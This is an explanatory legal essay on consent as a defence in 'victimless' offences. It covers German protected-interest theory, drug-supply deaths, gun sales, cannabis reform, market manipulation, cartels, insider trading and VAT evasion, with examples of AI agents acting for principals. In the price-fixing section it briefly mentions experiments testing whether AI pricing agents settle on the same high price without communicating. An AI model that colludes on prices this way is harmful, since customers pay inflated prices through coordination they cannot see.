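"Victimless offence" is a common name for crimes with no identifiable individual victim, and people often use it to argue that the crime should not exist. Heinze (2012), in *Victimless Crimes*, lists many acts that legislatures have punished although their harm is speculative, including gambling, loitering, blasphemy, contraception, adultery, flag burning and drug use. He finds that people use the label in two disputes. One is about whether the law should punish an act that harms only someone who validly agreed to it, and the other is about whether the act does any harm.

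Both disputes go back to *On Liberty* (1859), in which John Stuart Mill argued that society may coerce a person only "to prevent harm to others". Heinze distinguishes palpable harm, meaning significant physical, psychological or material damage, from putative harm, which amounts to outrage or disapproval. Liberals in Mill's tradition would generally punish only palpable harm. The best-known modern exchange was about private homosexual acts between consenting men in Britain. H. L. A. Hart took Mill's side, while the judge Patrick Devlin argued that the law had a vital role in upholding a society's most deeply held values.

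The river is not a doubtful case in either of Heinze's disputes, because the townspeople did not agree to anything and stomach illness is palpable. It looks victimless only because nobody can name the victims. The word "victimless" therefore covers a gambler who loses his own money, a blasphemer who offends his neighbours and a firm that contributes to an epidemic, without distinguishing between them.

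A serious objection to relying on accumulated harm, though, is that if lawmakers may add up small or merely probable effects, they can find a harm behind almost anything. Heinze points out that a government could ban adultery to prevent venereal disease, or blasphemy because the uproar might lead to violence, and that people did use the disease argument to defend laws against homosexuality during the AIDS epidemic. Offences that had rested on moral disapproval would then be justified by claims about statistical risk.

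Hefendehl's remedy is to require that a protected interest be something in the real world, subject to physical laws, and not an ideal value. In an example he borrows, the law bans water sports on a lake for three months of the year to protect a rare species of waterbird that breeds there. If the birds die out or change their breeding season and the ban stays the same, it no longer protects them. For accumulated harm, this requirement means asking for evidence that the acts add up to damage. A chemist can measure how much waste the river absorbs, but nobody has measured how many blasphemous remarks it takes to start a riot, which would in any case depend on what the rioters chose to do.

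### Public interests and the individuals behind them

Some German scholars go further and hold that no public interest deserves protection for its own sake. The personal theory of protected interests, whose best-known defender was Winfried Hassemer, treats a collective interest as legitimate only so far as it serves the personal development of individuals. On this view, clean water matters because people drink it, and honest courts matter because people need somewhere to take their disputes. The theory makes it harder for legislatures to justify a new offence by inventing a collective good.

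Hefendehl accepts the warning but objects to any version that would do without collective interests. He asks whether anyone can imagine a modern state without a working system of justice, secure money and functioning public bodies. He also observes that none of the theory's defenders really limits himself to collective interests derived from individual ones. Hassemer himself conceded that one could not deduce from the personal theory which conduct deserves punishment. The two sides are fairly close, since Hefendehl also holds that the criminal law should protect the environment for what it does for people, not for its own sake.

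A public interest can exist for the sake of individuals without each of them controlling a share of it. A lighthouse exists only to serve individual sailors, yet a captain who knows the coast by heart cannot authorise anyone to switch it off. A supporter of the personal theory can therefore hold that a private person's consent to polluting a river or forging money does not count.

The theory makes a practical difference where a supposed public interest is only a sum of individual ones. Hefendehl regards "road safety" as a sham collective interest made up of many people's separate interests in life, limb and property. Section 315c of the German Criminal Code makes it an offence for a drunk driver to endanger another person, and German lawyers disagree about whether the consent of a passenger who knowingly gets into the car makes a difference. The Federal Court of Justice considers her consent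 irrelevant because the offence protects traffic in general. Several commentators maintain that it protects the individuals in danger, so her consent can matter. Even then, she consents only for herself, not for a cyclist who has to swerve out of the way. Hefendehl also regards the "public health" that drug laws are supposed to protect as a sham collective interest, though this example is more disputed.

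Hörnle questions the search for a common foundation and proposes separate theories for crimes against persons and crimes against shared institutions and resources. She argues that protecting individual autonomy is not the most straightforward explanation for many offences against collective interests. People rely on institutions to live in their different ways, so the law protects institutions to preserve them for the future. A violent attack also calls for a response to the wrong that one person has done to another. Her approach suits the question of consent because it does not require identifying an injured individual in every case of banknote forgery. She leaves open the possibility that some protection of animals, and perhaps plants, rests on rights of their own. If so, tracing the interest back to human beings would miss part of it.

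### What the law should protect and what it does protect

Most of this debate is about which conduct legislatures ought to punish, and scholars disagree on whether the idea of a protected interest can answer that question. Mitsch (2019), in *Maßstäbe für wissenschaftliche Strafgesetzgebungskritik*, thinks the idea is no cure-all for excessive criminal law but gives many correct results, and that newer standards do no better in borderline cases. Hörnle calls the idea so thin as to be empty, because one could describe any state of affairs as a "good".

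The idea also helps in interpreting existing statutes, whether or not it works as a limit on legislatures. A lawyer asks what a provision protects to decide whose consent could matter under it. The provision may protect an interest that the lawyer thinks the criminal law should leave alone.

Germany's incest law shows the difference. Section 173 of the Criminal Code forbids intercourse between siblings even if both are willing adults. In 2008 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the ban and refused to treat the doctrine of protected interests as a constitutional limit on the legislature. Hassemer, by then a judge of that court, dissented and wanted to use the doctrine in deciding whether the law pursued a legitimate aim. *The Constitutional Deficiencies of the German 'Rechtsgutslehre'* defends the majority's position on the doctrine, while Hefendehl agrees with Hassemer that the interest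 supposedly behind the ban is not a real one. But siblings who rely on Hassemer's dissent still have no defence of consent under section 173. Courts apply the prohibition until the legislature repeals it or a court with the power to strike it down does so. How far an AI agent should defer to such a contested law is a separate question.

Finding out what an existing statute protects also takes some care. Hefendehl complains that German governments routinely name a protected interest for every new offence, however obscure that interest is. Chapter headings are no more reliable. The German criminal code's chapter on "offences against public order" includes forming a terrorist organisation, leaving the scene of an accident and trespassing in someone's home. An AI agent that relied on the heading would conclude that nobody can consent to another person entering their home, but a householder does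 so whenever she invites a guest in.

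## Drug and weapons offences: willing users, buyers and sellers

A single act can be two offences that protect different interests, so a person's consent may decide one charge and be irrelevant to the other. Drug cases show this best, because the user is often an adult who wanted the drug, and courts have had to decide who is responsible when that user dies.

### The syringe in the hostel

On 10 September 1996 Simon Kennedy visited a room in an English hostel where Marco Bosque was drinking with his roommate. Bosque asked for "a bit to make him sleep". Kennedy told him to take care not to go to sleep permanently, prepared a dose of heroin and handed him the syringe. Bosque injected himself, gave back the empty syringe and died. A jury convicted Kennedy of supplying a class A drug and of manslaughter.

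The manslaughter conviction stood for almost ten years. The CCRC, the public body that reviews possible miscarriages of justice in England, referred it back to the Court of Appeal in 2004. By then, judges in a similar case had ruled that the act causing death was the self-injection, which was not an offence, and that supplying the drug was a separate act. The Court of Appeal still upheld the conviction, but the House of Lords quashed it in October 2007, in *R v Kennedy (No 2)*.

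The blog post *Causing trouble* (2007) quotes the judgment's main passages. The Lords held that the criminal law treats informed adults of sound mind as able to decide for themselves, so Kennedy did not cause Bosque to inject the heroin. They borrowed a comparison from the scholar Glanville Williams, that urging a man to do something may make him much more likely to do it, but does not cause him to do it in the way a stove causes a kettle to boil. The prosecution also argued that Kennedy had "administered" a noxious substance, an offence under an Act of 1861. The Lords answered that either one person administers a drug to another or the other person takes it, but ordinarily not both.

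The Court of Appeal had asked when a supplier is guilty of manslaughter if the user freely injects the drug and dies. The Lords answered "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult never", as quoted in a later judgment published by The National Archives. They also overruled an earlier decision against a man who had held a belt tight around the user's arm during the injection.

Kennedy was still guilty of supplying heroin. Bosque was free to decide what risks to take with his own body, so his decision to take the heroin broke the causal link between Kennedy's act and his death. But his consent did not make the supply lawful, because the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 prohibits supply whether or not the recipient wants the drug.

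Even the first half of this result does not hold in every country. *Causing trouble* points out that using heroin is not itself an offence in the United Kingdom. In a country where it is, a supplier who prepares the syringe helps the user commit a crime, and that help could be the unlawful act that a manslaughter charge requires.

### Three decisions of the German federal court

Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) starts from a similar principle. The criminal code punishes killing or injuring someone else, so an adult who knowingly risks his own life commits no offence, and a person who supplies the means cannot be guilty of assisting one. The supplier becomes liable for injury or homicide only if he understands the danger better than the user does.

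Drug law restricts this principle. Section 30(1) no. 3 of the Narcotics Act sets a minimum of two years in prison for a person who supplies or administers a drug and recklessly causes the user's death. In 1990 the BGH held that the user's choice to run the risk does not block liability under this section (BGHSt 37, 179). It reasoned that the offence by its nature concerns people who die after taking drugs, and that such people have typically endangered themselves, so the legislature had already decided that self-endangerment should not protect the supplier. The supplier is liable under this section only if reckless, which means ignoring the possibility of death out of particular carelessness or indifference.

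BGH (2000) applied both rules to a single sale. A woman had received at least 10 grams of very pure heroin from Kyrgyzstan and sold it at 150 marks a gram. She warned her customers that it was strong and told them to sniff it rather than inject it. One 20-year-old suffered brain damage and fell into a waking coma. Another, also 20, sniffed his gram about a week later and died. The trial court sentenced her to four years for drug trafficking, but the prosecution also wanted a conviction for negligent homicide.

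The BGH refused because the dead man had been healthy, sober and not addicted, and had understood the warning. He knew that the first buyer was in a coma after taking heroin, though not that they shared a dealer. The seller had told him how strong the drug was, which was the only important thing she knew better than he did. The trial court had also found that she was not reckless, so section 30 did not apply. His free decision spared her a second conviction, but the sale was still unlawful and the trafficking conviction stood. The BGH also allowed the trial court to count both the coma and the death against her in sentencing.

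The outcome changes if the buyer is mistaken about the risk. In BGH (2009), a supplier handed over heroin, believing it was cocaine, and faced liability for negligent homicide as well as the supply offence. Oğlakcıoğlu (2010), in *Drogen in der strafrechtlichen Klausurbearbeitung*, explains that the supplier was responsible for the user's mistake and could have discovered it with a simple check.

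The defendant in BGH (2001), reported as BGHSt 46, 279, had far better motives. He was a Swiss theologian, aged 83 by the time of the judgment, who had founded an association to help incurably ill people die. A Berlin doctor with multiple sclerosis, who by then could barely move, asked for his help. After satisfying himself that her mind was clear and her wish firm, he obtained 10 grams of pentobarbital on prescription in Switzerland and brought it into Germany in April 1998. Three grams is normally fatal. He dissolved the drug in a glass of water, and she drank it, lost consciousness within three minutes and died within half an hour.

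The BGH accepted that she had ended her own life freely and that helping her was therefore no homicide, but it upheld his conviction for importing and supplying a narcotic. The rule that assisting a suicide is not punishable covered only the assistance itself. The drug offence endangered other interests, because the authorities had listed pentobarbital as a substance whose handling is in principle dangerous to public health. The court rejected defences based on human dignity and necessity, stressing the priority of protecting life and the fact that he was neither her doctor nor a relative.

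He had not known that pentobarbital was a controlled narcotic in Germany. The court considered this mistake avoidable, since he had done the same thing in about 50 German cases and never made enquiries. An AI agent could make the same mistake if it carefully checked a recipient's wishes but not the legal status of the substance.

The prosecution also wanted a conviction under section 30 for recklessly causing her death. The BGH repeated that an individual cannot waive the protection of public health, but held that the aggravated offence did not cover a fully responsible suicide. The legislature had created the offence in response to rising deaths among addicts and occasional users, and its range of two to 15 years in prison was far out of proportion to this case. The court replaced the fine with a warning, keeping the fine in reserve, because the defendant had acted selflessly and put bystanders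 at relatively little risk. The legislative history and the penalty range are better grounds for the result than the woman's freedom, since it is a little odd for her freedom to narrow an offence meant to protect public health, which was not hers to give up.

In 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court recognised a right to end one's own life and to seek help in doing so. Buying pentobarbital for that purpose still requires official permission, and in November 2023 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that seriously ill claimants were not entitled to it.

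In BGH (2003), reported as BGHSt 49, 34, the defendant gave the injection himself. He and an alcoholic acquaintance had agreed to share a gram of heroin. The defendant injected his half first and felt only mildly intoxicated. The acquaintance tied off his own arm, but his hands shook too much to hold the needle, so he held out his arm and asked the defendant to inject him. He died soon afterwards, with a blood alcohol level of 2.33 per mille. The trial court in Kiel sentenced the defendant to two and a half years for bodily injury causing death, together with unlawfully administering a narcotic.

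This time the defendant had injured another person and had not merely helped someone to take a risk, so the injury charge depended on whether the man's consent was valid. As explained earlier, section 228 of the Criminal Code makes consent to injury ineffective if the act is contrary to morality. The trial court had inferred immorality from the fact that the injection was a drug offence. The BGH rejected this inference and separated the two charges:

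- Consent could not affect the drug charge, because that offence protects public health, which was not the user's to give up.
- The public interest in drug control could not settle the injury charge, which concerned the man's own body. There the question was how gravely the act endangered him.

The BGH saw no universally accepted moral standard under which taking illegal drugs, or giving them to a willing person, is always immoral. Injecting someone becomes immoral when it puts them in concrete danger of death, as this injection did because of the man's poor health and the alcohol. But the defendant might not have realised how great the danger was, and such a mistake of fact would rule out an intentional offence. The BGH therefore quashed the whole judgment and ordered a new trial, at which the trial court would also have to examine whether the dying man had been capable of consenting. The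 BGH found no fault with the drug conviction as such.

In BGH (2019), a case about narcotics given to an incurably ill person, the court again held that a separate ban on an act does not necessarily make consent to the injury immoral.

Some scholars find the distinction between handing someone a syringe and injecting them arbitrary. Puppe (2010), in *Wer sich in Gefahr begibt, kommt darin um*, imagines a volunteer who dies in a dangerous drug trial, and asks whether the doctor's responsibility should depend on whether he injected the substance or let the volunteer swallow it. The distinction matters much less under the Narcotics Act, which prohibits both administering a drug and supplying it for immediate use. An AI agent that orders heroin for its principal will not inject the drug, but supply offences do not require the supplier to do so.

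### Whose health is public health?

All three decisions rest on the assumption that "public health" is an interest the user cannot give up. Hefendehl doubts that it is a genuine collective interest. Suppose a dealer sells to 80 well-informed adults and 20 people who are children or severely addicted. If public health is only the sum of individuals' health, the dealer wrongs only the 20, because the other 80 accepted the risk to their own health. Buyers who know their concert tickets are fake are likewise not defrauded. But if public health is a shared good, all 100 sales damage it.

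Adam (2020), in *Die Rechtsgüter des BtMG und das Recht auf Selbstgefährdung*, sides with the critics. He derives from the German constitution a right to endanger oneself, as long as others do not suffer, and concludes that drug law is inconsistent with it. About 141,000 people in Germany died from smoking in 2017, against about 1,400 drug deaths in 2019, yet the official policy on tobacco was to persuade adults rather than coerce them. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because far more people smoke than take heroin and because prohibition may itself keep drug deaths down. It does show that concern for health alone has not led the legislature to override people's choices about tobacco.

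Adam also argues that section 30 protects the user's own life, not public health, and that BGHSt 37, 179 is therefore wrong. He has a point, since the offence is complete only when a particular person dies. But the BGH also relied on what the legislature had decided about self-endangerment, and that reason holds even if the section protects only the user.

The German criminal-law scholar Claus Roxin defends the ban on selling drugs without relying on a shared good. According to Adam, Roxin argues that free sale would make the spread of drugs uncontrollable and endanger people who cannot decide responsibly, above all minors. On this view, the law may forbid all 100 sales to protect the 20 vulnerable customers. Adam objects that this does not explain why selling to a responsible adult is wrong, or why that adult should be punished for possession. A defender of Roxin could reply to the first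 point that a seller loses control of a drug after selling it, so an adult buyer's consent is weak evidence of who will end up taking it. This reply is much less convincing for a gram that someone keeps for personal use.

Others argue from addiction. Rainer Zaczyk thinks the law should protect everyone, including people who freely choose to take drugs, from the danger of addiction, a view Adam considers strongly paternalistic. Michael Köhler argues that drug use typically leads to a loss of freedom and so cannot count as an exercise of it. He would punish people who supply drugs but not those who acquire them for themselves.

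Supporters of the shared-good view point to effects outside the user's life, such as the burden on health insurance and the thefts that pay for a habit. These effects are real, although alcohol has similar ones and most countries allow its sale. The dispute most strongly challenges possession offences, on which even defenders of the supply ban disagree. It does not give a willing user's consent any legal effect. The BGH treats the Narcotics Act as protecting both individual and public health, and a user's consent can waive only the protection of individual health.

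### Possession, before anyone is hurt

German law punishes buying and possessing drugs, but not drug use as such. Because nobody can use a drug without buying or possessing it, Adam compares the result to a wall around an act that is nominally legal.

Possession offences prohibit a risk before it turns into harm. The prosecution has to prove that the defendant had the prohibited item, but not that anyone suffered or was about to. Suppose that 1,000 people each keep an unlicensed pistol at home and that five of them will shoot somebody within the year. Nobody can tell in advance which five, so the law forbids all 1,000 pistols. The other 995 owners will have harmed no one, and they may have had the consent of everyone in the house. But the law was meant to protect the five victims, and nobody could have identified them beforehand to ask for their consent.

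Such laws restrict many careful people in order to stop a few dangerous ones, and the American philosopher Douglas Husak argues for limits on them in *Overcriminalization* (2008). His conditions include that the risk be substantial, that the ban reduce it, and that the state punish creating a risk only if it could also punish someone who caused the same harm directly and on purpose. A ban on unlicensed pistols easily meets the last condition, since shooting another person is a crime, but a ban on possessing a gram of cocaine for one's own use meets it less easily. If the feared harm is to the owner's health, the ban meets the condition only if the state could also punish people for deliberately ruining their own health. Otherwise the ban has to be justified by harm to others, which reopens the dispute about public health.

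Husak addresses his conditions to legislatures. A court applying a valid possession offence does not ask whether the particular owner was careful, so an AI agent cannot infer that an order is lawful just because its principal is responsible and harm is unlikely.

### A private gun sale

US federal law bars several groups of people from possessing firearms, including most people convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. It also forbids anyone to sell a gun to someone they know, or have reasonable cause to believe, belongs to one of these groups. Licensed dealers must run a background check. Federal law generally doesn't require one from a private person selling to someone in the same state, though some states do.

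Suppose a man tells his AI agent to sell his hunting rifle for $500. A neighbour with an old burglary conviction offers the full price because he wants to hunt deer, and neither man deceives the other. If the neighbour knows about his conviction and takes the rifle, he commits a federal offence by possessing it. The seller also commits one if he knows or has reason to believe that the neighbour has that conviction.

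The agent may find out before the seller does that the neighbour buying the gun is not allowed to own one. While arranging a time to meet, the neighbour might write that he prefers private sellers because a shop would turn him down. That message is a reason to suspect that he is barred from owning a gun, and the agent should take it seriously. Suppose the agent reports the message and the seller answers, "I know about the burglary. He's a good man and I'm happy to sell to him." This answer makes things worse, even though it would settle any doubt in a sale of garden furniture, because it shows that the seller has the knowledge that makes the gun sale a crime.

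The seller owns the rifle and can give up his ownership of it. But the ban protects people whom a barred owner might shoot, and neither man can accept that risk for them. The neighbour may well be harmless, but he still needs a public decision that restores his right to own a gun, such as a pardon or relief from the Attorney General, who can lift the bar for an individual under federal law.

A gun sale can be criminal even if everyone involved can legally own a gun. In *Abramski v. United States* (2014), a former police officer bought a pistol from a dealer for his uncle, who was legally entitled to have one. He stated on the dealer's form that he was the actual buyer. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four, because the form lets the dealer check and record who will get the gun. The uncle's agreement and clean record made no difference. An AI agent that fills in such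 a form for its principal would need to ask who the gun is for.

### When the legislature moves the line

A legislature can lift these prohibitions, but private agreements cannot. Until 31 March 2024 the German Narcotics Act covered cannabis along with heroin and cocaine. Since 1 April 2024 the Consumer Cannabis Act has allowed adults to carry up to 25 grams in public, keep up to 50 grams at home and grow up to three plants. Licensed associations may also grow cannabis for their members. An adult carrying 20 grams in Berlin was therefore committing an offence on 31 March but not on 1 April, although her willingness had not changed.

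Some consensual transfers of cannabis remain illegal after the reform. Selling cannabis outside the permitted channels is still a crime, and a person who grows three plants may not give part of the harvest to a friend, even if both are adults and no money changes hands. An AI agent that has learned only that "Germany legalised cannabis" would wrongly treat that gift as legal, while one that relied on a 2023 textbook would refuse to help a principal look after three lawful plants.

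In the United States the answer also depends on the state. By the end of 2025, 24 states had legalised recreational cannabis for adults, while the federal Controlled Substances Act still prohibited it. The discussion of licences considers how much a state's permission counts against a federal ban. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to speed up moving marijuana from Schedule I, the strictest federal category, to Schedule III. Such an order starts a procedure but does not itself change the schedule. Even if marijuana were moved, recreational sales would not become legal, because Schedule III drugs remain controlled and generally require a prescription.

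Legislatures also tighten the rules. In 2018 Congress removed hemp, meaning cannabis with very little of the intoxicant delta-9 THC, from the Controlled Substances Act, and shops began selling intoxicating drinks and sweets made from it. In November 2025 Congress narrowed the definition to exclude most of these products, effective a year later. An agent with a standing order to ship a case of these drinks every month would have to check the law before each delivery, because a shipment that was legal one month could be a crime the next, even with the same sender, customer and drinks.

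## Market manipulation and tax evasion: deals in which every party agrees

In some economic offences, the parties' consent is part of what the prosecutor sets out to prove, as well as being no defence. If two traders agree to sell each other the same shares at prearranged prices, for example, their agreement can be an element of market manipulation. In theft, by contrast, the owner's consent removes an element of the offence, as when she agrees to lend her car.

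### Six trades and no new owner

A wash trade is a sale in which the same person is, in substance, both buyer and seller. Suppose an investor controls two brokerage accounts, A and B. Account A holds 10,000 shares of a small company, and the shares last traded at $10.00. She tells her AI agent to sell all 10,000 from A to B at $10.00, back to A at $10.10, to B at $10.20, and so on up to $10.50.

After six trades the shares are back in account A. That account has paid out $3,000 more than it received, but the money went to account B, so apart from fees the investor is no richer or poorer. The exchange has reported sales of 60,000 shares and a price rise of 5%. An outsider who takes the rise as a sign of real demand buys 2,000 shares at $10.50. If the price then falls back to $10.00, he loses $1,000.

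Section 9(a) of the US Securities Exchange Act of 1934 prohibits trades that involve "no change in the beneficial ownership" of the shares if their purpose is to create a false or misleading appearance of active trading. The beneficial owner is whoever receives the gains and bears the losses, whatever name is on the account.

If account B belonged to a friend instead, each trade would change the ownership, so it would not strictly be a wash trade. But Section 9(a) also prohibits matched orders, in which a person with the same misleading purpose places an order knowing that someone else is placing an opposite order of substantially the same size, at substantially the same time and price. That knowledge usually comes from an agreement. If the AI agent asks about the friend and the investor answers, "Don't worry, he knows all about it", she has confirmed the fact that makes the order illegal.

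Section 4c(a) of the Commodity Exchange Act, in title 7 of the U.S. Code, covers futures and swaps, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as the price of wheat. It bans wash sales, fictitious sales and "accommodation trades", in which one trader obliges another by taking the other side of a prearranged deal. It also bans any transaction used to report a price that is not "a true and bona fide price". Even offering to enter into one of these deals is illegal. Another paragraph forbids anyone to enter into a swap knowing that the other party will use it to defraud a third person, so an otherwise lawful deal can again become unlawful if the counterparty explains that plan beforehand.

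The EU rule depends less on purpose. Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation, as consolidated in December 2024 (European Union, 2024), covers any trade, order or other behaviour that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. It also covers behaviour that fixes a price at an abnormal or artificial level. An annex lists warning signs, including trades that do not change the beneficial owner. Breaches of the regulation lead to administrative penalties, and a companion directive requires most member states to make serious, intentional cases a crime.

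### The price on everyone's screen

US law partly treats the outsider who overpaid as the victim of an ordinary fraud. Under section 9(f), anyone who bought or sold at a price affected by the manipulation can sue those who willfully took part, within one year of discovering the facts and within three years of the violation. But the offence does not depend on the outsider's loss. The investor breaks section 9(a) once she makes the trades for the forbidden purpose, even if nobody else buys a share.

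Suppose the outsider had found out about the scheme and bought anyway, as a gamble. He could hardly complain of being deceived, but the price everyone else sees would still be false. A pension fund might use it to value its holdings, and a bank might rely on it when lending against the shares. The recitals to *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), the original text of the Market Abuse Regulation, identify the interest at stake as the integrity of financial markets and public confidence in them. The regulation remains in force, and its latest consolidated version is dated 5 June 2026.

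More generally, Sullivan and Simester think it permissible to consider the effects on the commercial system as a whole when deciding what counts as consent to a business deal. For example, a sale obtained by fraud normally remains valid until the victim cancels it, partly because an innocent third party may have bought the goods in the meantime. People outside a deal rely on outward signs that the parties made it willingly. A wash trader abuses that reliance by making one person look like a willing buyer and a willing seller.

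The investor can still do many things with her own shares, such as moving them from one account to the other without a market trade or giving them to the friend. But she cannot accept a misleading price on everyone else's behalf.

Public authorities can permit some trading that affects prices. Under Article 13 of the EU regulation, a national regulator may recognise an "accepted market practice" after considering factors such as its transparency and whether it helps people find buyers and sellers. The regulator must first consult the EU's securities authority, and it must review the practice at least every two years. Acceptance in one country's market does not extend to another's. A trader who relies on such a practice must also show legitimate reasons for the trades. Central banks pursuing monetary policy are exempt from the regulation. In the United States, traders may stabilise the price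 of a security only within rules set by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator.

### Price-fixing

A cartel is a group of competitors who agree not to compete. Suppose three firms supply all the concrete in a district at £100 a cubic metre and sell 1,000 cubic metres a month. They agree to charge £110, and sales fall to 900. Their customers now pay £9,000 a month more for the concrete they still buy, and some people put off building a garage or a barn. The offence exists only because all three firms consented.

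Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 makes it a felony, punishable by up to ten years in prison for an individual, to enter into a contract or conspiracy in restraint of trade. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court treated price-fixing as illegal in itself, so defendants cannot argue that the price they chose was reasonable. Prosecutors also do not need to prove that anyone paid that price, because the crime is complete when the competitors agree.

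Other jurisdictions use criminal law more sparingly. The EU enforces its prohibition, in Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, with fines on companies of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover, but not with prison. Germany punishes bid-rigging as a crime under section 298 of its Criminal Code and deals with most other price-fixing through administrative fines. The United Kingdom has a criminal cartel offence with a maximum of five years in prison, but the offence does not apply if the arrangement provides for customers to be told the relevant facts before they agree to buy. A cartel that meets this condition can still break the civil competition rules.

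A firm that sells concrete may set its own price. If it tells its AI agent to raise the price to £110, the agent may do so, and may take rivals' published price lists into account. But the agent may not write to a rival's agent proposing that both charge £110. In 2015 an online poster seller pleaded guilty in the United States to agreeing with competitors to align their prices on Amazon's marketplace. The people involved had reached the agreement themselves and then used pricing software to carry it out. It is less clear how the law should treat pricing agents that settle on the same high price without communicating, a behaviour researchers have tested for in experiments with AI models.

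Legislatures can exempt some agreements. In the United States, the Capper-Volstead Act of 1922 allows farmers to market their produce through cooperatives. Dairy farmers in a cooperative may therefore agree on a milk price, but two supermarkets that buy the milk may not agree on what to charge for it.

### James O'Hagan and the source's permission

Insider trading is harder to classify than wash trades or cartels, because countries disagree about what is wrong with it. The leading American case is *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997). James O'Hagan was a partner in a Minneapolis law firm that the British company Grand Metropolitan hired in 1988 for a possible takeover of Pillsbury, a food company. He did no work on the matter, but he bought Pillsbury shares and options while the plan was secret. He paid just under $39 a share. After Grand Metropolitan announced its bid, the price rose to nearly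 $60, and he made more than $4.3 million.

O'Hagan did not work for Pillsbury and owed its shareholders no special duty, so he was not a traditional insider. The prosecution relied instead on the misappropriation theory, under which a trader commits fraud by secretly using information that someone has entrusted to him. The Supreme Court accepted the theory. The US Court of Appeals for the First Circuit later explained it with an example. If Sally tells Joe something about her corporation in confidence and Joe trades on it without telling her, he commits fraud by deceiving her.

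The Supreme Court accepted that, under this theory, someone who tells the source he plans to trade, or gets its authorisation, does not deceive it and so does not violate section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, the general anti-fraud provision. This holds even if the source objects, although trading against its wishes may still breach a duty under state law. O'Hagan would have had to tell both his firm and Grand Metropolitan, because he owed a duty of loyalty to each.

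The First Circuit limited this defense in *SEC v. Rocklage* (2006). The chief executive of a drug company told his wife that a clinical trial had failed. She had an understanding with her brother that she would pass on bad news about the company. Her husband tried to talk her out of it when she told him her plan, but she told her brother anyway, and her brother sold his shares. The SEC alleged that she had obtained the information from her husband by deception. The court allowed the case against her to continue because telling him her plan afterward did not undo the alleged deception.

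Justice Thomas, who dissented from the Supreme Court's acceptance of the theory, found the exception for disclosure hard to justify. The people who sold their Pillsbury shares at $39 missed the rise to $60 whether or not O'Hagan's firm knew what he was doing. The majority conceded that authorised trading may affect the market in the same way, but replied that section 10(b) requires deception. This matters for the four-step argument because a private source's agreement can defeat the charge by removing an element of the offence, even though the majority also thought that the prohibition protected a public interest, the integrity of the market. To predict the effect of consent, a lawyer therefore has to know both the purpose of the offence and how a legislature or court has defined it.

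Even American law does not always give the source this power. In a tender offer, a bidder seeking to take over a company offers to buy shares directly from its shareholders. SEC Rule 14e-3 generally forbids trading on secret information about such a bid, even if the trader has breached no duty to anyone. Telling his firm and its client that he planned to trade would not have protected O'Hagan under that rule. The Supreme Court upheld the rule as applied to him, but left open whether it could also apply to a bidder's allies who buy shares with the bidder's permission.

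### The same purchase in Boston and Frankfurt

When no takeover is involved, the source's permission can decide the case. Suppose a privately owned hospital chain decides to buy all its scanners from a small listed manufacturer, which does not yet know of the decision. An accountant at the chain asks the owner whether she may buy shares in the manufacturer before he announces the order, and he says yes. She buys 1,000 shares at 40 and gains 12,000 when the news raises the price to 52.

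If the manufacturer's shares trade only in the United States, she has probably not committed insider trading under section 10(b), because she deceived neither her employer nor anyone else who had entrusted her with the information, and she owed the manufacturer's shareholders no duty. If the shares trade in Frankfurt, she has committed insider dealing. Article 8 of the Market Abuse Regulation requires only that she had precise, unpublished information likely to move the price significantly, obtained it through her job, and used it to buy. The regulation makes no exception for cases where the source of the information agrees to the trade. Placing the order from Boston would not help her, since the regulation also covers conduct outside the EU that concerns shares traded in the EU.

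The European Union explains the difference in the recitals. It describes insider dealing as taking unfair advantage of people who lack the information, and says investors' confidence is based on the assurance that they will be on an equal footing. The people who sold at 40 to the accountant were not on an equal footing with her, and the hospital's owner could not agree to that on their behalf.

The owner could not lawfully have bought the shares himself either. Article 9(5) allows people to act on their own decision to trade, since otherwise nobody could lawfully buy shares after deciding to. But a decision to order scanners is not a decision to trade in shares, so the owner was giving permission for something he was not free to do himself.

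Consent has a limited role in the EU rules. Before announcing a deal, a company may sound out potential investors and tell them inside information. To be sure this counts as a proper disclosure, the company must meet several conditions. These include getting the investor's consent to receive the information and warning the investor to keep it confidential and not trade on it. By consenting, the investor accepts these restrictions and gains no permission to trade. An AI agent that handles a fund's email could consent in a short reply and so prevent the fund from trading in that company for weeks.

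American law also adopted the equal-information approach in the 1960s, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Comparing Insider Trading in the US and Europe* (2014), before the Supreme Court rejected it in favour of one based on fiduciary duty, meaning a duty of loyalty. A contributor to Oxford Law Blogs (2024) adds that US and EU law will reach the same conclusion in many cases despite their different starting points. That is plausible, because most people who trade on secret information do so without asking permission, and such people, including O'Hagan, would be guilty under either system.

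The same contributor cites studies suggesting that countries with stricter insider-trading laws generally have more informative share prices, more liquid markets and a lower cost of capital. If so, the public interest behind the EU rule can be measured, as Hefendehl wants. But countries that pass strict market laws may also have better courts and accountants, so the correlation does not show how much the laws themselves contribute. An AI agent cannot simply apply the theory it finds more convincing. It needs to know where the shares trade, because that determines which rule applies.

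### A £1,000 job for cash

Tax evasion harms the treasury, which is not a party to the deal. Suppose a builder in England charges £1,000 to repair a wall. He is registered for value added tax (VAT), which adds 20% at the standard rate, so the customer should pay £1,200 and the builder should pass £200 of it to HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority. Instead, the builder suggests £1,100 in cash with no invoice, and the customer agrees.

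| | Honest job | Cash deal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | £1,200 | £1,100 | £100 better off |
| Builder keeps, before income tax | £1,000 | £1,100 | £100 better off |
| Treasury receives in VAT | £200 | £0 | £200 worse off |

The builder and his customer have split £200 that was due to the treasury, without creating any new value. The treasury loses more if the builder also leaves the payment out of his income tax return. An honest builder who quoted £1,200 may also have lost the job, though she was not a party to the deal.

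Section 72 of the UK's Value Added Tax Act 1994 makes it an offence to be knowingly concerned in the fraudulent evasion of VAT by oneself or another person. The maximum sentence rose from seven to 14 years in February 2024. Because the offence covers evasion by another person, the customer can be guilty too if she agrees to the price to help the builder cheat. As with matched orders, her knowledge and agreement are evidence against her.

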